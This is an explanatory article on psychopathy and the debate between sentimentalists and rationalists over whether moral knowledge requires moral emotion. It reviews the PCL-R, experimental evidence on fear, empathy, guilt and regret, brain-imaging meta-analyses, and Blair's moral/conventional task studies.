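# Psychopathy and whether moral knowledge needs moral emotion

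## What is psychopathy, and why is it used to test ideas about morality?

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits: callousness, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, a habit of manipulating people, and impulsive and antisocial conduct. Everyone has these traits to some degree, and psychologists call someone a psychopath when many of them are pronounced. Psychopaths can usually follow an argument, know the law, and can say that robbery and assault are wrong, but they seem to lack much of the guilt, fear and concern for others that normally go with saying so. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know right from wrong without such feelings, and psychopathy looks like a natural experiment on the question.

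### The history of the idea

Histories of psychopathy often begin in 1835 with the English physician James Cowles Prichard and his term "moral insanity". He defined it as a "morbid perversion" of the feelings, affections, temper and habits, quoted in Augstein's *J. C. Prichard's Concept of Moral Insanity*, and added that the intellect stays sound. He probably wasn't describing psychopaths, although the definition resembles later descriptions of them. The psychiatrist Whitlock, in *A Note on Moral Insanity and Psychopathic Disorders*, went back to the original cases and found people with mania, epilepsy and obsessional neurosis, and a man of 46 who almost certainly had early dementia. Nearly all of them had been of good character until they fell ill. "Moral" in the 1830s often meant "emotional" as opposed to "intellectual", and Prichard mostly used it that way. Whitlock suggests that the idea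 of psychopathy descends instead from "moral imbecility", a later Victorian label for people who had shown vicious or criminal tendencies since childhood.

The modern picture of psychopathy comes from Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist at a state hospital in Georgia. According to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*, about an eighth of his patients fitted no existing diagnosis. They conversed pleasantly and passed mental examinations, but their records described wrecked lives. One of them, a boxer called Max, sculpted religious figures out of chewed bread and talked the staff into giving him a studio and then parole. Soon after his release, he got into a bar fight and beat his wife. Another patient's mother believed that her daughter sincerely meant to stop doing terrible things, but said "she doesn't mean it enough to matter". Cleckley (1941), *The Mask of Sanity*,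 defined psychopathy by 16 criteria, including charm, absence of nervousness, deceptiveness, lack of remorse and inability to love. Violence was not essential, and some of the people he described worked as doctors, professors or businessmen.

Cleckley compared the psychopath to a colour-blind man who has learned which things other people call red. "He can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands", Cleckley wrote, in a passage that Larsen (2020) quotes at length in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* Cleckley called the defect "semantic", meaning that experiences such as love or shame lack their usual significance for the person who talks about them, not that the person has a problem with language.

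The best-known summary of this idea is that psychopaths "know the words but not the music". Mitchell and Blair (2000), in *State of the art*, trace the line to a short 1962 paper by the psychologists Johns and Quay on how psychopathic and neurotic military offenders respond to social reward in a verbal learning task. It has been repeated ever since as though it were a finding, but it began as a clinical impression. Experiments have to settle whether it is true of moral words in particular.

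### How psychologists measure psychopathy

Most of those experiments rely on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed from Cleckley's description. A trained rater interviews the person, reads his records, and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40. As Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018), in *Psychopathy*, explain, researchers in North America usually call someone a psychopath from 30 points upwards, and many in Europe do so from 25. Eighteen of the items fall into two factors, each with two facets:

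| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; conning or manipulating others |
| 1 | Affective | lack of remorse or guilt; shallow affect; callousness or lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| 2 | Lifestyle | need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility |
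| 2 | Antisocial | poor behavioural controls; early behavioural problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility |

The remaining two, promiscuous sexual behaviour and many short marriages, belong to no facet.

The four affective items in this table carry 8 of the 40 points, so a man could score zero on all of them, including remorse and empathy, and still reach 32. Someone with full marks for charm, lying, callousness and lack of remorse, but nothing on the lifestyle and antisocial items, gets 16 points, or 20 with the two items that belong to neither factor, and falls short of even the European cut-off. Both profiles are extreme. The two factors correlate at about 0.5, according to Noba's *Psychopathy*, a teaching module for students, so people high on one tend to be fairly high on the other. But the interpersonal and affective traits are associated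 with narcissism, low empathy and planned aggression, while the lifestyle and antisocial traits are associated with impulsiveness, angry aggression and drug or alcohol problems. A study that reports only total scores can therefore miss an effect specific to the affective facet, which is the one that matters for questions about guilt.

The scores also form a continuum. The threshold of 30 is a convention, as the philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong points out in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*. He estimates that under one per cent of the general population are psychopaths, but the share was about 20 per cent among the imprisoned men Hare tested. Most PCL-R research has studied male prisoners, because psychopathy is more common among them and prisons keep the records that a rater needs. The findings may therefore reflect prison, poor schooling or drug use as well as psychopathy, so good studies compare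 psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners.

For students and members of the public, researchers mostly use questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised has 154 items, and the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure has 58, divided into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Questionnaires are quick and cheap, but they depend on honest answers, and people who score high are by definition inclined to lie. They also do not seem to measure quite the same thing as the checklist. Among people who have taken both kinds of test, total scores correlate at only about 0.3 to 0.45, and agreement is weakest on the interpersonal and affective traits. Jurjako and colleagues cite one study of prisoners in which the PCL-R's interpersonal and affective traits and a questionnaire's "fearless dominance" scale had opposite correlations with tests of mental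 control, although the two are supposed to measure the same thing. A result from students with high questionnaire scores may therefore not apply to prisoners who score above 30 on the checklist, or the other way round.

Writers often call high scorers outside prisons and clinics "subclinical psychopaths", but they use "subclinical" in two ways. In *They know the words but not the music*, Mackenzie and Logan use it for people with a milder form of the whole condition, whose psychopathic traits fall below the clinical level. In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, the legal scholar Nerantzi (2025) uses it for people who have the core traits, such as lack of remorse and skill at manipulation, without the impulsive and erratic ones. Such people may be extremely callous but well organised.

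Psychopathy has little in common with psychosis, though the two are easy to confuse. People with psychosis lose touch with reality, typically through delusions or hallucinations, and psychopathy involves neither. Psychopathy is closer to antisocial personality disorder. The first two editions of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual followed Cleckley, but the third replaced his conception with a diagnosis based on conduct: fighting, lying, stealing and truancy in childhood, then rule-breaking, aggression and irresponsibility in adult life. The change made diagnosis more reliable but left out much of what interested Cleckley, since someone can meet such criteria and still feel intense guilt. Psychopathy is not an official diagnosis in the manual.

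### Moral emotions and the two kinds of empathy

Moral emotions are those tied to the interests of others or to one's own wrongdoing. Nerantzi sorts them into four groups: emotions about oneself, such as guilt, shame and regret; emotions that condemn others, such as anger and disgust; emotions that praise others, such as elevation, the uplift people feel at an act of great goodness; and compassion for those who suffer. Anger is not always a moral emotion. A man who explodes at a slow waiter is not indignant at a wrong, so a bad temper, which falls under poor behavioural controls on the PCL-R, is not evidence of moral feeling.

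Empathy is a broader capacity. Affective empathy means sharing, or being moved by, what another person feels. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks or feels, without having to share it. A swindler who targets lonely people relies on cognitive empathy, while affective empathy would get in his way. The PCL-R's items suggest that psychopathic people should resemble him, since it is hard to manipulate people one cannot read. A questionnaire study by Međedović and colleagues, summarised by Jurjako and colleagues, gives some support for this. One of its four scales measured the inability to understand other people's emotions, and scores on it correlated much less closely with callousness, manipulation and egocentricity than those three did with one another. Difficulty in reading others may therefore not be a core part of psychopathy.

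### Three claims in one

Philosophers argued about an imagined figure called the amoralist long before they took an interest in the PCL-R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes someone apparently rational and strong-willed who seems to make moral judgments but remains "utterly indifferent" to them. If such a person is possible, that would count against motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has at least some motivation not to do it. Moral rationalists, who hold that moral judgment depends on reason and that moral requirements are requirements of reason, would also have to explain how someone could reason well and not care. Sentimentalists, who hold that moral judgment depends on emotion, can say that the amoralist only appears to make moral judgments. Zarpentine notes that psychopaths are a frequent real-life example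 in this argument.

The example of psychopathy combines the claims that psychopathic people judge correctly which acts are wrong, that they feel less about such acts than others do, and that they act badly. Each claim can be true or false. If psychopathic people do feel less, what follows depends on whether the other two claims are true.

| Do they judge correctly? | Do they act badly? | What it would mean, if they also feel less |
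|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | People can tell right from wrong with little moral emotion, but may need the emotion in order to act on it. Sentimentalists and internalists have to deny that these are real moral judgments. |
| Yes | No | Neither moral knowledge nor decent conduct needs much moral emotion. Rationalists could hardly ask for more. |
| No | Yes | Feeling and knowledge fail together, as sentimentalists predict. A common cause, such as poor reasoning, might explain both failures equally well. |
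| No | No | Moral knowledge seems to need emotion, while habit or fear of punishment is enough for good behaviour. |

If psychopathic people felt as much as anyone else, they could not show that moral knowledge survives without emotion. Those who judged correctly would be ordinary wrongdoers if they acted badly, and there would be nothing to explain if they behaved well. If they judged wrongly, that would show that emotion is not enough for moral knowledge, however they behaved.

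The claims are not equally testable. Prisoners get points on the PCL-R for juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record, so choosing men who score above 30 almost guarantees a group with a history of bad conduct. They also get points for lack of remorse, so testing the claim about feeling requires evidence from outside the checklist, such as bodily responses to other people's distress. The checklist does not score what the men say about right and wrong. Early experiments suggested that they confuse moral wrongs with breaches of convention, but later ones have put that in doubt.

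Larsen objects that many researchers assume psychopaths have no emotions, and so expect them to be unable to make moral judgments at all. He thinks they more likely have weaker emotions and, as a result, somewhat different judgments. If he is right about the emotions, a prisoner who feels a third of the usual guilt but makes all the usual moral judgments is weak evidence against sentimentalism, because a sentimentalist can answer that a third is enough.

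Whether psychopaths make moral judgments also depends on what counts as one. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, reports that the leading sentimentalist Jesse Prinz thinks psychopaths only seem to comprehend morality and lack moral concepts like ours. Sinnott-Armstrong draws on the insanity defence's distinction between knowing that an act is forbidden and appreciating that it is wrong, and argues that psychopaths have only the knowledge. Both descriptions may be right. But anyone who discounts every correct verdict because no feeling came with it has made emotion part of the definition of moral judgment, and then no discovery about psychopaths could count against sentimentalism. Kumar (2016), in *Psychopathy and internalism*, tries to avoid this with a criterion for moral judgment that favours neither side in advance. By that criterion, he finds that psychopaths' capacity for moral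 judgment is impaired but not entirely absent.

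## How much do psychopathic people lack guilt, fear and concern for others?

A person might show little guilt because they cannot feel it, or because they feel it only weakly, as Larsen suspects psychopaths do. They might also be able to feel guilt but seldom do so, because their attention is on something else when other people would feel it. Some psychologists think this failure of attention is the main problem in psychopathy.

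Experiments can help decide between these possibilities, but emotion is hard to measure. Researchers ask people what they feel, record bodily reactions such as sweating or blinking, test how well people read others, or scan their brains. These methods sometimes give conflicting results, and much of the confusion about psychopathy comes from treating a result from one method as a result about emotion in general.

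### Fear

Fear may matter for moral learning even though it is not itself a moral emotion, since a child who dreads punishment has a reason to stop hitting people before he has a better one. In 1957 the American psychologist David Lykken tested whether psychopathic people lack this dread. He built a maze with 20 steps, and at each step the player had to choose one of four levers. One lever was correct and moved the player on, while one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. Players could therefore learn both the correct path and which wrong levers to avoid. Prisoners who fitted Cleckley's description learned the path about as well as other people, but they were worse at avoiding the shocks.

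Lykken took this to mean that such people do not become afraid when they should expect punishment. But a player who felt the usual fear and ignored it would get just as many shocks, and so would one who concentrated so hard on the path that he never noticed which levers gave shocks.

Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil (2016) argued in *Parsing fear* that most later studies had used "fear" for quite different things, measured in different ways. They separated the components of fear, in particular the automatic detection of a threat and the conscious feeling of being afraid, and pooled the available studies. Psychopathic people had trouble detecting and responding to threats, but there was little evidence that they felt less afraid. According to Medical Xpress (2016), this was the first empirical evidence that the automatic and conscious processes can be affected independently within one psychiatric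 disorder.

This finding is almost the reverse of the popular picture, in which the psychopath talks about fear without feeling any. But little evidence of a difference in conscious fear is weaker than evidence of no difference, and researchers mostly measure conscious fear by asking people about it. Psychopathic people are not the most reliable witnesses, and someone who understands his own emotions poorly could call a racing heart fear because he knows that is the usual word.

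Evidence from bodily reactions depends less on participants' honesty. In *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues considered only physiological responses to threat in male offenders whom trained raters had assessed for psychopathy. Their analysis of Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective traits, drew on 12 studies with 1,112 men. They analysed the two factors separately. This matters because researchers have often linked Factor 1 to muted reactions and Factor 2, the lifestyle and antisocial traits, to unusually strong ones. If both links are real, a man who scores high on both factors may have ordinary reactions, and a study that uses only total scores could miss both links.

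Joseph Newman, another American psychologist, explains the missing reactions differently. He thinks that psychopathic people have trouble noticing anything outside whatever they are concentrating on. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* describes this as an "early bottleneck" in attention. Newman and his colleagues tested the idea with the startle reflex. People blink at a sudden loud noise, and they blink harder when they are already afraid. In the test, prisoners saw letters whose colour warned them of a possible electric shock. Psychopathic prisoners blinked about as hard as the others when the task was to identify the colour, but their reaction was weaker when the task was about some other feature of the letter.

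If Newman is right, psychopathic people have an intact capacity for fear, and the right instructions can bring it out. They would still be less fearful than others in everyday life, where nobody tells them to attend to the danger. Attention also does not seem to be the whole problem. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of how the components of psychopathy relate to moral decisions, notes that psychopathic people can respond to emotional information when they attend to it but do not appear to use it in the decisions that follow.

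### Concern for others

Concern for others is much closer to morality than fear is. In 1997 the British psychologist James Blair and his colleagues showed 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners slides of people in distress, threatening things and neutral things. They recorded the prisoners' skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly. The psychopathic prisoners reacted less than the others to the distress, but the groups did not differ on the threatening or neutral slides. Blair thinks that children learn not to harm people partly through their reactions to distress, and his theory predicts this pattern. But with only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in the reaction to threat, so it is better evidence that psychopathic prisoners react less to distress than that they react normally to threat.

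*The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025) pools 13 studies of adults. People with high levels of psychopathic traits recognised emotions less well, by 0.24 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.41), and the impairment extended to positive emotions as well as negative ones. If psychopathic people were insensitive to suffering in particular, one might expect them to have trouble recognising fearful and sad faces but not happy ones. An earlier meta-analysis by Dawel and colleagues, summarised by Song, Jones and colleagues in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (2023), also found a general difficulty, not one specific to fear or sadness. Inattention or lack of interest in the test could produce this general difficulty.

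A difference of 0.24 standard deviations is small. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the curves overlap by about 90 per cent. The average person in the psychopathic group would then recognise faces better than about 41 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

The true difference between extreme groups might be larger, because in over half of the studies that used the PCL-R and reported scores, the "high" group's average was under the usual threshold of 30. One study in the review, by Barwiński, divided 78 male offenders into three groups by score. The highest-scoring group, which had only 19 men, identified 50 per cent of the faces correctly, the middle group 60 per cent and the lowest group 71 per cent. But Glass and Newman found no difference between 50 prisoners who scored at least 30 and 61 who scored 20 or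 below. Another study found that people with high levels of psychopathy spent less time looking at emotional faces but recognised them just as accurately, which is easier to explain by attention than by an inability to read faces.

Psychologists also test "theory of mind", which is roughly the same as cognitive empathy. Blair and others have suggested that psychopathic people are fairly good at this and fail only at sharing other people's feelings. Song and colleagues tested the idea by pooling 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants, who did tasks with right and wrong answers, such as spotting a social blunder in a story or judging someone's state of mind from a photograph of the eyes. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse. The correlation was −0.126, about the same size as the difference in recognising faces, and it accounts for under 2 per cent of the variation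 in scores.

The detailed results also count against the swindler theory. The interpersonal and affective traits, which include charm and manipulation, were associated with slightly worse performance than the lifestyle and antisocial traits (correlations of −0.130 and −0.112). The gap is statistically significant but too small to matter much. In prisons and psychiatric institutions the correlation was −0.107, and its interval included zero. The evidence does not show that psychopathic people are especially good or bad at reading others. Most of them seem to be about as good at it as anyone else, which is enough to manipulate people.

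The evidence on affective empathy, which psychopathic people are supposed to lack, is hard to interpret. Song and colleagues describe two reviews from 2022. Campos and colleagues concluded that the different dimensions of psychopathy relate differently to cognitive and affective empathy. Burghart and Mier found that people with more psychopathic traits scored lower on an empathy questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, though the size of the difference depended on which traits they considered. But the questionnaire's four scales (empathic concern, perspective taking, personal distress and fantasy) do not correspond well to the modern distinction between cognitive and affective empathy. People also rate their own concern for others on it, and psychopathy questionnaires cover callousness, so the two kinds of questionnaire partly measure the same thing and their scores are bound to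 correlate.

Burghart and Mier also considered alexithymia, difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. If some psychopathic people have trouble telling what they feel, then one who says "I felt nothing" may have had a weak or confusing feeling, and one who says "I felt terrible" may be guessing at the expected answer. Researchers can't distinguish such answers from accurate ones by self-report alone, so studies that measure bodily and brain responses are useful despite their small samples.

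Meffert and colleagues (2013) used brain imaging to test whether psychopathic offenders are unable to share other people's feelings or are able to but don't. The offenders and a comparison group watched short films of one hand touching another, for instance affectionately or painfully. When they simply watched, the brain areas that are active when people experience such touches themselves responded less in the psychopathic group. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the difference between the groups became much smaller.

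As in Newman's work on fear, the reaction was weak when nobody asked for it and much closer to normal when the task required it. This doesn't show that psychopathic people can feel compassion at will, because activity in brain areas that represent touch could mean that someone is vividly imagining the sensation, as a torturer might, without minding that the other person is in pain. The result is better evidence that psychopathic people can share others' feelings than that they can care about them.

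### Guilt and regret

Lack of remorse is an item on the PCL-R, so low guilt is partly built into the diagnosis. A useful test has to measure guilt in some other way and show how much less of it psychopathic people feel, or when they feel it.

*Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* reports a study that used a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. The second players also said how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less. People with higher total scores on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory expected less guilt (correlation −0.33), and people with higher scores on its first factor returned less money (−0.26). With another questionnaire, the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, the correlation between total scores and guilt was only −0.09.

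The two results for guilt may not conflict, because the interval around the smaller one runs from −0.41 to 0.24, which includes the larger one. Taken at face value, the larger correlation would mean that psychopathic traits account for about 11 per cent of the variation in expected guilt. This relationship is stronger than those for faces or theory of mind, as we would expect if guilt is more central to psychopathy, but many high scorers would still expect to feel as guilty as anyone else. It also concerns hypothetical guilt about small sums of money. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites related evidence from several studies of moral dilemmas, in which people with high psychopathy found moral conflicts less unpleasant than others did.

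Regret is easier to produce in a laboratory, because it only requires a bad bet. *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* (Baskin-Sommers, Stuppy-Sullivan and Buckholtz, 2016) describes a gambling task in which 62 men chose between two wheels of fortune and said how they felt about the outcome, including when they learned that the other wheel would have paid more. Men with high psychopathy scores reported feeling at least as bad about this as men with low scores. Most people also consider beforehand which choice they are more likely to regret, but this influenced men with high scores less. In the Harvard Gazette's *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (2017), one of the researchers described this as "almost like a blindness to future regret".

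The men who made least use of anticipated regret had also been to prison more often. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues suggest that antisocial behaviour in psychopathy comes less from being unable to feel negative emotions than from failing to combine information about rules, drawbacks and goals into predictions that could guide a choice. This would also explain Lykken's maze results quite well, since his psychopathic prisoners presumably disliked the shocks when they got them. It fits the review *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases*, which reports that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt more intense regret than others in the gambling task, but psychopathy was not associated with less intense regret.

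The study measured psychopathy with a questionnaire, not a formal diagnosis, as Quartz's *Psychopaths actually do feel regret, new research finds* points out, so its results may not apply to prisoners with very high PCL-R scores. A more important limit for philosophers is that regret about a bet is not a moral emotion. A burglar can regret choosing a house with an alarm without feeling guilty about the people who live there. Baskin-Sommers made the same distinction when discussing the findings: "Regret is self-focused, whereas remorse involves another", according to Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths Can Regret Bad Decisions, But Don’t Learn From Them*. So the experiment refutes the idea that psychopathic people have no negative feelings about their own choices, but leaves open whether they feel remorse.

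### Brain imaging

Brain scans once seemed likely to settle the question. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, sometimes become irresponsible and insensitive to others. The best-known case is Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived a severe injury to this area in the nineteenth century. Several theories therefore attribute psychopathy to poor functioning in this area or nearby ones. If they were right, psychopathic people might have a physical defect in the system that produces moral emotion.

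Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, collected 101 brain-imaging studies of adults, 77 of brain activity and 24 of brain structure. The studies included 1,573 tests for a relationship between psychopathy and three regions in the middle of the frontal lobes, and 85.4 per cent of the results were not significant. The significant results were also inconsistent in location. Researchers had reported 14 points of lower activity in the ventromedial area in people with higher total psychopathy scores, but only four of these points were mostly inside that area.

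Earlier summaries had also contradicted each other. One meta-analysis linked psychopathy to too much activity in the upper part of the medial frontal cortex, and another had linked it to too little. A theory that could explain both results would predict little about activity in that region.

Null results don't prove that psychopathic brains are normal. The studies of ventromedial activity had an average sample of 63 people, and a study of that size would detect a relationship as small as the one Song and colleagues found for theory of mind only about a quarter of the time. The significant results also lean in the expected direction. Of 455 tests in that area, 34 found less activity in people with more psychopathic traits and 15 found more, whereas chance alone would produce about 11 of each at the usual threshold. There may therefore be a weak tendency towards reduced activity, although tests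 within a study are not independent and journals prefer positive findings.

However, if small samples were obscuring a substantial effect, it should be clear in larger ones. The smallest studies, which averaged 22 participants, had null results in 93.6 per cent of their tests of the ventromedial area, and the largest, which averaged 123, had them in 81.7 per cent. That drop is far smaller than one would expect if a defect in this area defined psychopathy.

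Reductions were somewhat more common in studies using empathy tasks. Three of the eight studies that related ventromedial activity during such tasks to total psychopathy found at least one reduction. But only one of six studies found any reduction related to the interpersonal and affective traits, which include callousness, compared with three of six for the lifestyle and antisocial traits. I would not base a theory on such small numbers in either direction, but they make it hard to claim that scans have identified the brain basis of the lack of concern for others.

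The review is less relevant to the idea that psychopathic people can respond but usually don't. Deming and colleagues left out analyses of interactions between task conditions, which researchers would use to test whether an instruction to empathise helps psychopathic people more than others. They include Meffert's study, with one reduced and three null results for the ventromedial area, but these results don't show whether the instruction made a difference.

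### Absence, reduction or failure to engage?

The evidence that psychopathic people completely lack these emotions is weak. They report fear and regret, and their startle reactions can be normal when they attend to a threat. Across the eight studies that measured psychopathy with both a clinical checklist and a questionnaire, the pooled correlation between total scores and performance or responsiveness on emotional tasks was −0.01. For the interpersonal and affective traits, it was 0.02. The tasks ranged from naming expressions to gambling, so the pooled results could hide a deficit in one particular emotion. But if psychopathic people had no emotions, their results should differ more clearly from other people's.

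Psychopathic people probably do react less than others, most clearly in their automatic reactions to threats and perhaps in their reactions to other people's distress. Part of the reduction seems to come from not engaging, because their reactions are closer to normal when a task or an instruction demands them. I find this the most plausible reading, but it depends heavily on a few experiments with small groups, and on the assumption that people who can respond when told to also have that capacity in ordinary life. They may instead be making a special effort in the laboratory and producing a substitute for the usual response.

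If psychopathic people can feel concern but often fail to engage it, the argument about moral knowledge is harder to settle than it would be under either alternative. Suppose a man feels some concern when he attends to his victim's pain but rarely attends to it. If he knows that assault is wrong, a sentimentalist can say he learned this on the occasions when he did feel something. A rationalist can reply that he still knows it when he feels nothing. Both could be correct, because the sentimentalist's claim is about how people acquire moral concepts and the rationalist's is about what they need in order to use them.

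Averages also hide differences between individuals. A small average deficit could mean that nearly all psychopathic people feel slightly less guilt or concern than others, or that a few feel almost none while the rest are normal. Philosophers need to study those few, if they exist. A high PCL-R score is not enough to identify them, so finding them would require measuring guilt and concern in individuals, repeatedly and by more than one method.

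## What did the first experiments on moral and conventional wrongs find?

Asking a man convicted of assault whether assault is wrong reveals little, because his trial will have taught him the expected answer. In the 1990s James Blair therefore used a less familiar question, whether the act would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it. His results became the best-known evidence that psychopathic people lack moral knowledge, though later writers have often reported them backwards.

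### How the moral/conventional task works

The test grew out of the work of the American psychologist Elliot Turiel, a student of Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg had proposed that moral thinking develops in stages, and that young children at first equate doing wrong with disobeying and getting punished. Turiel argued that even young children recognise two kinds of rule. Moral rules, such as the standard example of the rule against hitting, protect people's welfare and rights. Conventional rules keep a group running smoothly, and another group could manage well with different ones. For example, some schools don't require pupils to raise their hands before speaking.

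In the moral/conventional task, an experimenter describes someone breaking a rule, usually a child at school, and asks about four things:

- whether the act was all right (permissibility)
- how bad it was (seriousness)
- why it was bad (reasons)
- whether it would have been all right if the teacher had said that anyone could do it (authority)

When told that a boy hit another child in the playground, most people say that this was not all right and was quite bad. They explain that it hurt the other child. If the experimenter adds that the teacher had allowed hitting that day, they say it would still have been wrong, and many would think worse of the teacher.

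Now suppose a girl talks during a lesson. Most people again say that this was not all right, so their answers about permissibility don't distinguish talking from hitting. But they rate talking as less bad, and they explain that it is against the rules or disturbs the class. They see nothing wrong with it if the teacher has allowed talking.

A wrong is authority-independent if it would still be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. According to Sackris, people who take the task also tend to think that moral wrongs, unlike breaches of convention, are wrong at other times and in other places.

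Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports that children as young as three reliably sort acts in this way. They say that talking in class, or wearing clothes meant for the other sex, is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that hitting or pulling hair is not. This was hard to reconcile with Kohlberg's picture of early childhood, because a child who thought that "wrong" meant "forbidden by grown-ups" would have to accept the teacher's permission to hit.

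Levy adds that authority-independence is not peculiar to morality. Most concepts apply because of the facts, whatever anyone in charge says. A heavy box stays heavy if a teacher calls it light, and hitting still hurts if a teacher permits it. A child who says hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission may connect the wrongness with the pain, but she may also have learned "never hit anyone" as a rule without exceptions and never thought about why. Researchers can't tell these children apart by asking about authority, so they also need to ask for reasons. Most people who say hitting is wrong even with permission also cite the pain it causes, but Blair's offenders tended not to.

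### From a victim's distress to a sense of wrong

Blair chose the task because he had a theory about how children come to pass it. He proposed that humans have a "violence inhibition mechanism", which makes them stop when someone they are attacking shows distress. The idea came from studies of animals, some of which stop fighting when an opponent signals submission. Levy's review of *The Psychopath*, a 2005 book by Blair and two colleagues, presents the mechanism as innate and common to many mammals.

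According to the theory, this reflex leads to moral judgment in several steps. A small boy hits his sister and she cries. Her crying triggers the mechanism, so he feels an unpleasant jolt and stops. After this has happened several times, he associates hitting with the jolt, and the mere thought of hitting someone becomes unpleasant. He also learns to imagine how the other child would feel, which can produce the same unpleasant feeling even when nobody is crying. When he asks himself why hitting is bad, he thinks of the child who gets hurt. He comes to think of hitting as wrong in itself, even if a teacher permits it, because permission wouldn't stop his sister crying.

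Nobody cries when a pupil talks in class. It is unpleasant only because the teacher disapproves, and the disapproval disappears if the teacher allows talking. The theory therefore explains why ordinary children answer differently about the two acts, and it doesn't assume that anyone teaches them the distinction.

*Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, a later article by Blair, explains that this kind of learning is ordinary conditioning in which the victim's distress serves as the punishment. Lykken had instead attributed psychopathy to a lack of fear of ordinary punishment. In *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, a 1995 commentary, Blair and Morton rejected that approach, claiming that there was no evidence that children acquire morality through punishment and that drawing a child's attention to the victim works best. They also noted that much of this learning happens with teachers and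 other children, away from the parents. Someone who felt little at a victim's distress would miss these lessons however often adults punished him, even if he could tell that the victim was upset, as Blair and Morton thought psychopathic people can.

Blair's theory is weak where it moves from "unpleasant" to "wrong". A child who watches a nurse vaccinate a screaming baby sees as much distress as one who watches a fight, and may well dislike needles afterwards, but he doesn't usually conclude that vaccination is wrong. Something other than a reflex response to crying must separate the two cases, perhaps an understanding of what the nurse is trying to do. So even if Blair is right that children must react to distress in order to learn that hitting is wrong, that reaction can't be enough.

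Blair later developed a broader account, the "integrated emotion systems" model. *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (2005) reviews the violence inhibition mechanism alongside rival models and then presents this successor. In the newer model, victims' distress still teaches people not to harm others, but the learning depends on general brain systems, especially the amygdala, that associate actions with good and bad outcomes.

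The theory in its original form predicted that psychopathic people would not distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones if they lacked the mechanism or had a weak one. It also seems to predict that they would treat moral wrongs as conventional. A man for whom hitting never acquired its special unpleasantness would judge it wrong only because a rule forbids it, as he does talking in class. If the teacher lifted both rules, he should say that both acts were fine.

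### Blair's three studies

Blair published the first test of the prediction in the journal *Cognition* in 1995. He compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders, all men and most of them white. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, the men were patients in psychiatric hospitals, in the legal category "Psychopathic Disorder". English mental health law used this term for people whose disorder made them unusually aggressive or irresponsible. Such people would not necessarily score high on Hare's checklist, the PCL-R, so Blair used it to form his groups. He also matched the groups for IQ, a sensible precaution, since intelligent people may be better at guessing what an experimenter wants to hear.

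The men heard eight short stories about children at school. Four described moral transgressions, such as a child hitting another, and four described conventional ones, such as a boy wearing a skirt. The non-psychopathic offenders gave the usual answers, saying that the moral acts, much more than the conventional ones, would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them. The psychopathic offenders did not make this distinction.

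However, their error was the opposite of the one the theory suggests. Levy points out that they tended to say none of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who allowed them. They treated talking in class the way most people treat hitting. The table shows the difference in simplified form, since the results are group tendencies and not every man's answers.

| Who is answering | Hitting, if the teacher allows it | Talking in class, if the teacher allows it |
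|---|---|---|
| Most people, including Blair's comparison group | Still wrong | Fine |
| Blair's psychopathic offenders | Still wrong | Still wrong |
| Someone who thinks that all rules are mere conventions | Fine | Fine |

The psychopathic offenders gave the same verdict on the moral acts as everyone else. Their mistake, if it was one, concerned the conventional acts, since they didn't treat talking in class as something a teacher can permit. Their answers about authority alone don't show that they fail to see that hitting is wrong whatever a teacher says.

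The men's reasons were more unusual than their verdicts about hitting. Psychopathic offenders referred to the victim's welfare less often than the others did. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, says they often miss what really makes an act wrong and simply appeal to "the rules".

These findings come from 20 men in two groups of ten. With groups that small, the averages have to differ by almost a whole standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a study that does find a difference is likely to exaggerate it. The absence of a clear distinction in the psychopathic group is even weaker evidence. Some of the ten may have drawn the distinction even though the group average didn't show it, and a modest tendency to draw it could easily fall short of significance.

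In a second study published the same year, "Is the psychopath 'morally insane'?", Blair and his colleagues replicated the result for transgressions, which is some evidence that the first result was not due to chance. But the offenders did not show the same failure when asked about good deeds.

The exception for good deeds fits Blair's theory fairly well. The mechanism responds to distress, so its absence should affect what people think about hurting someone more than what they think about kindness. But the same exception would appear if psychopathic offenders were simply trying to look strict by condemning every transgression. Good deeds offer little to condemn, so their answers about them would still be closer to normal.

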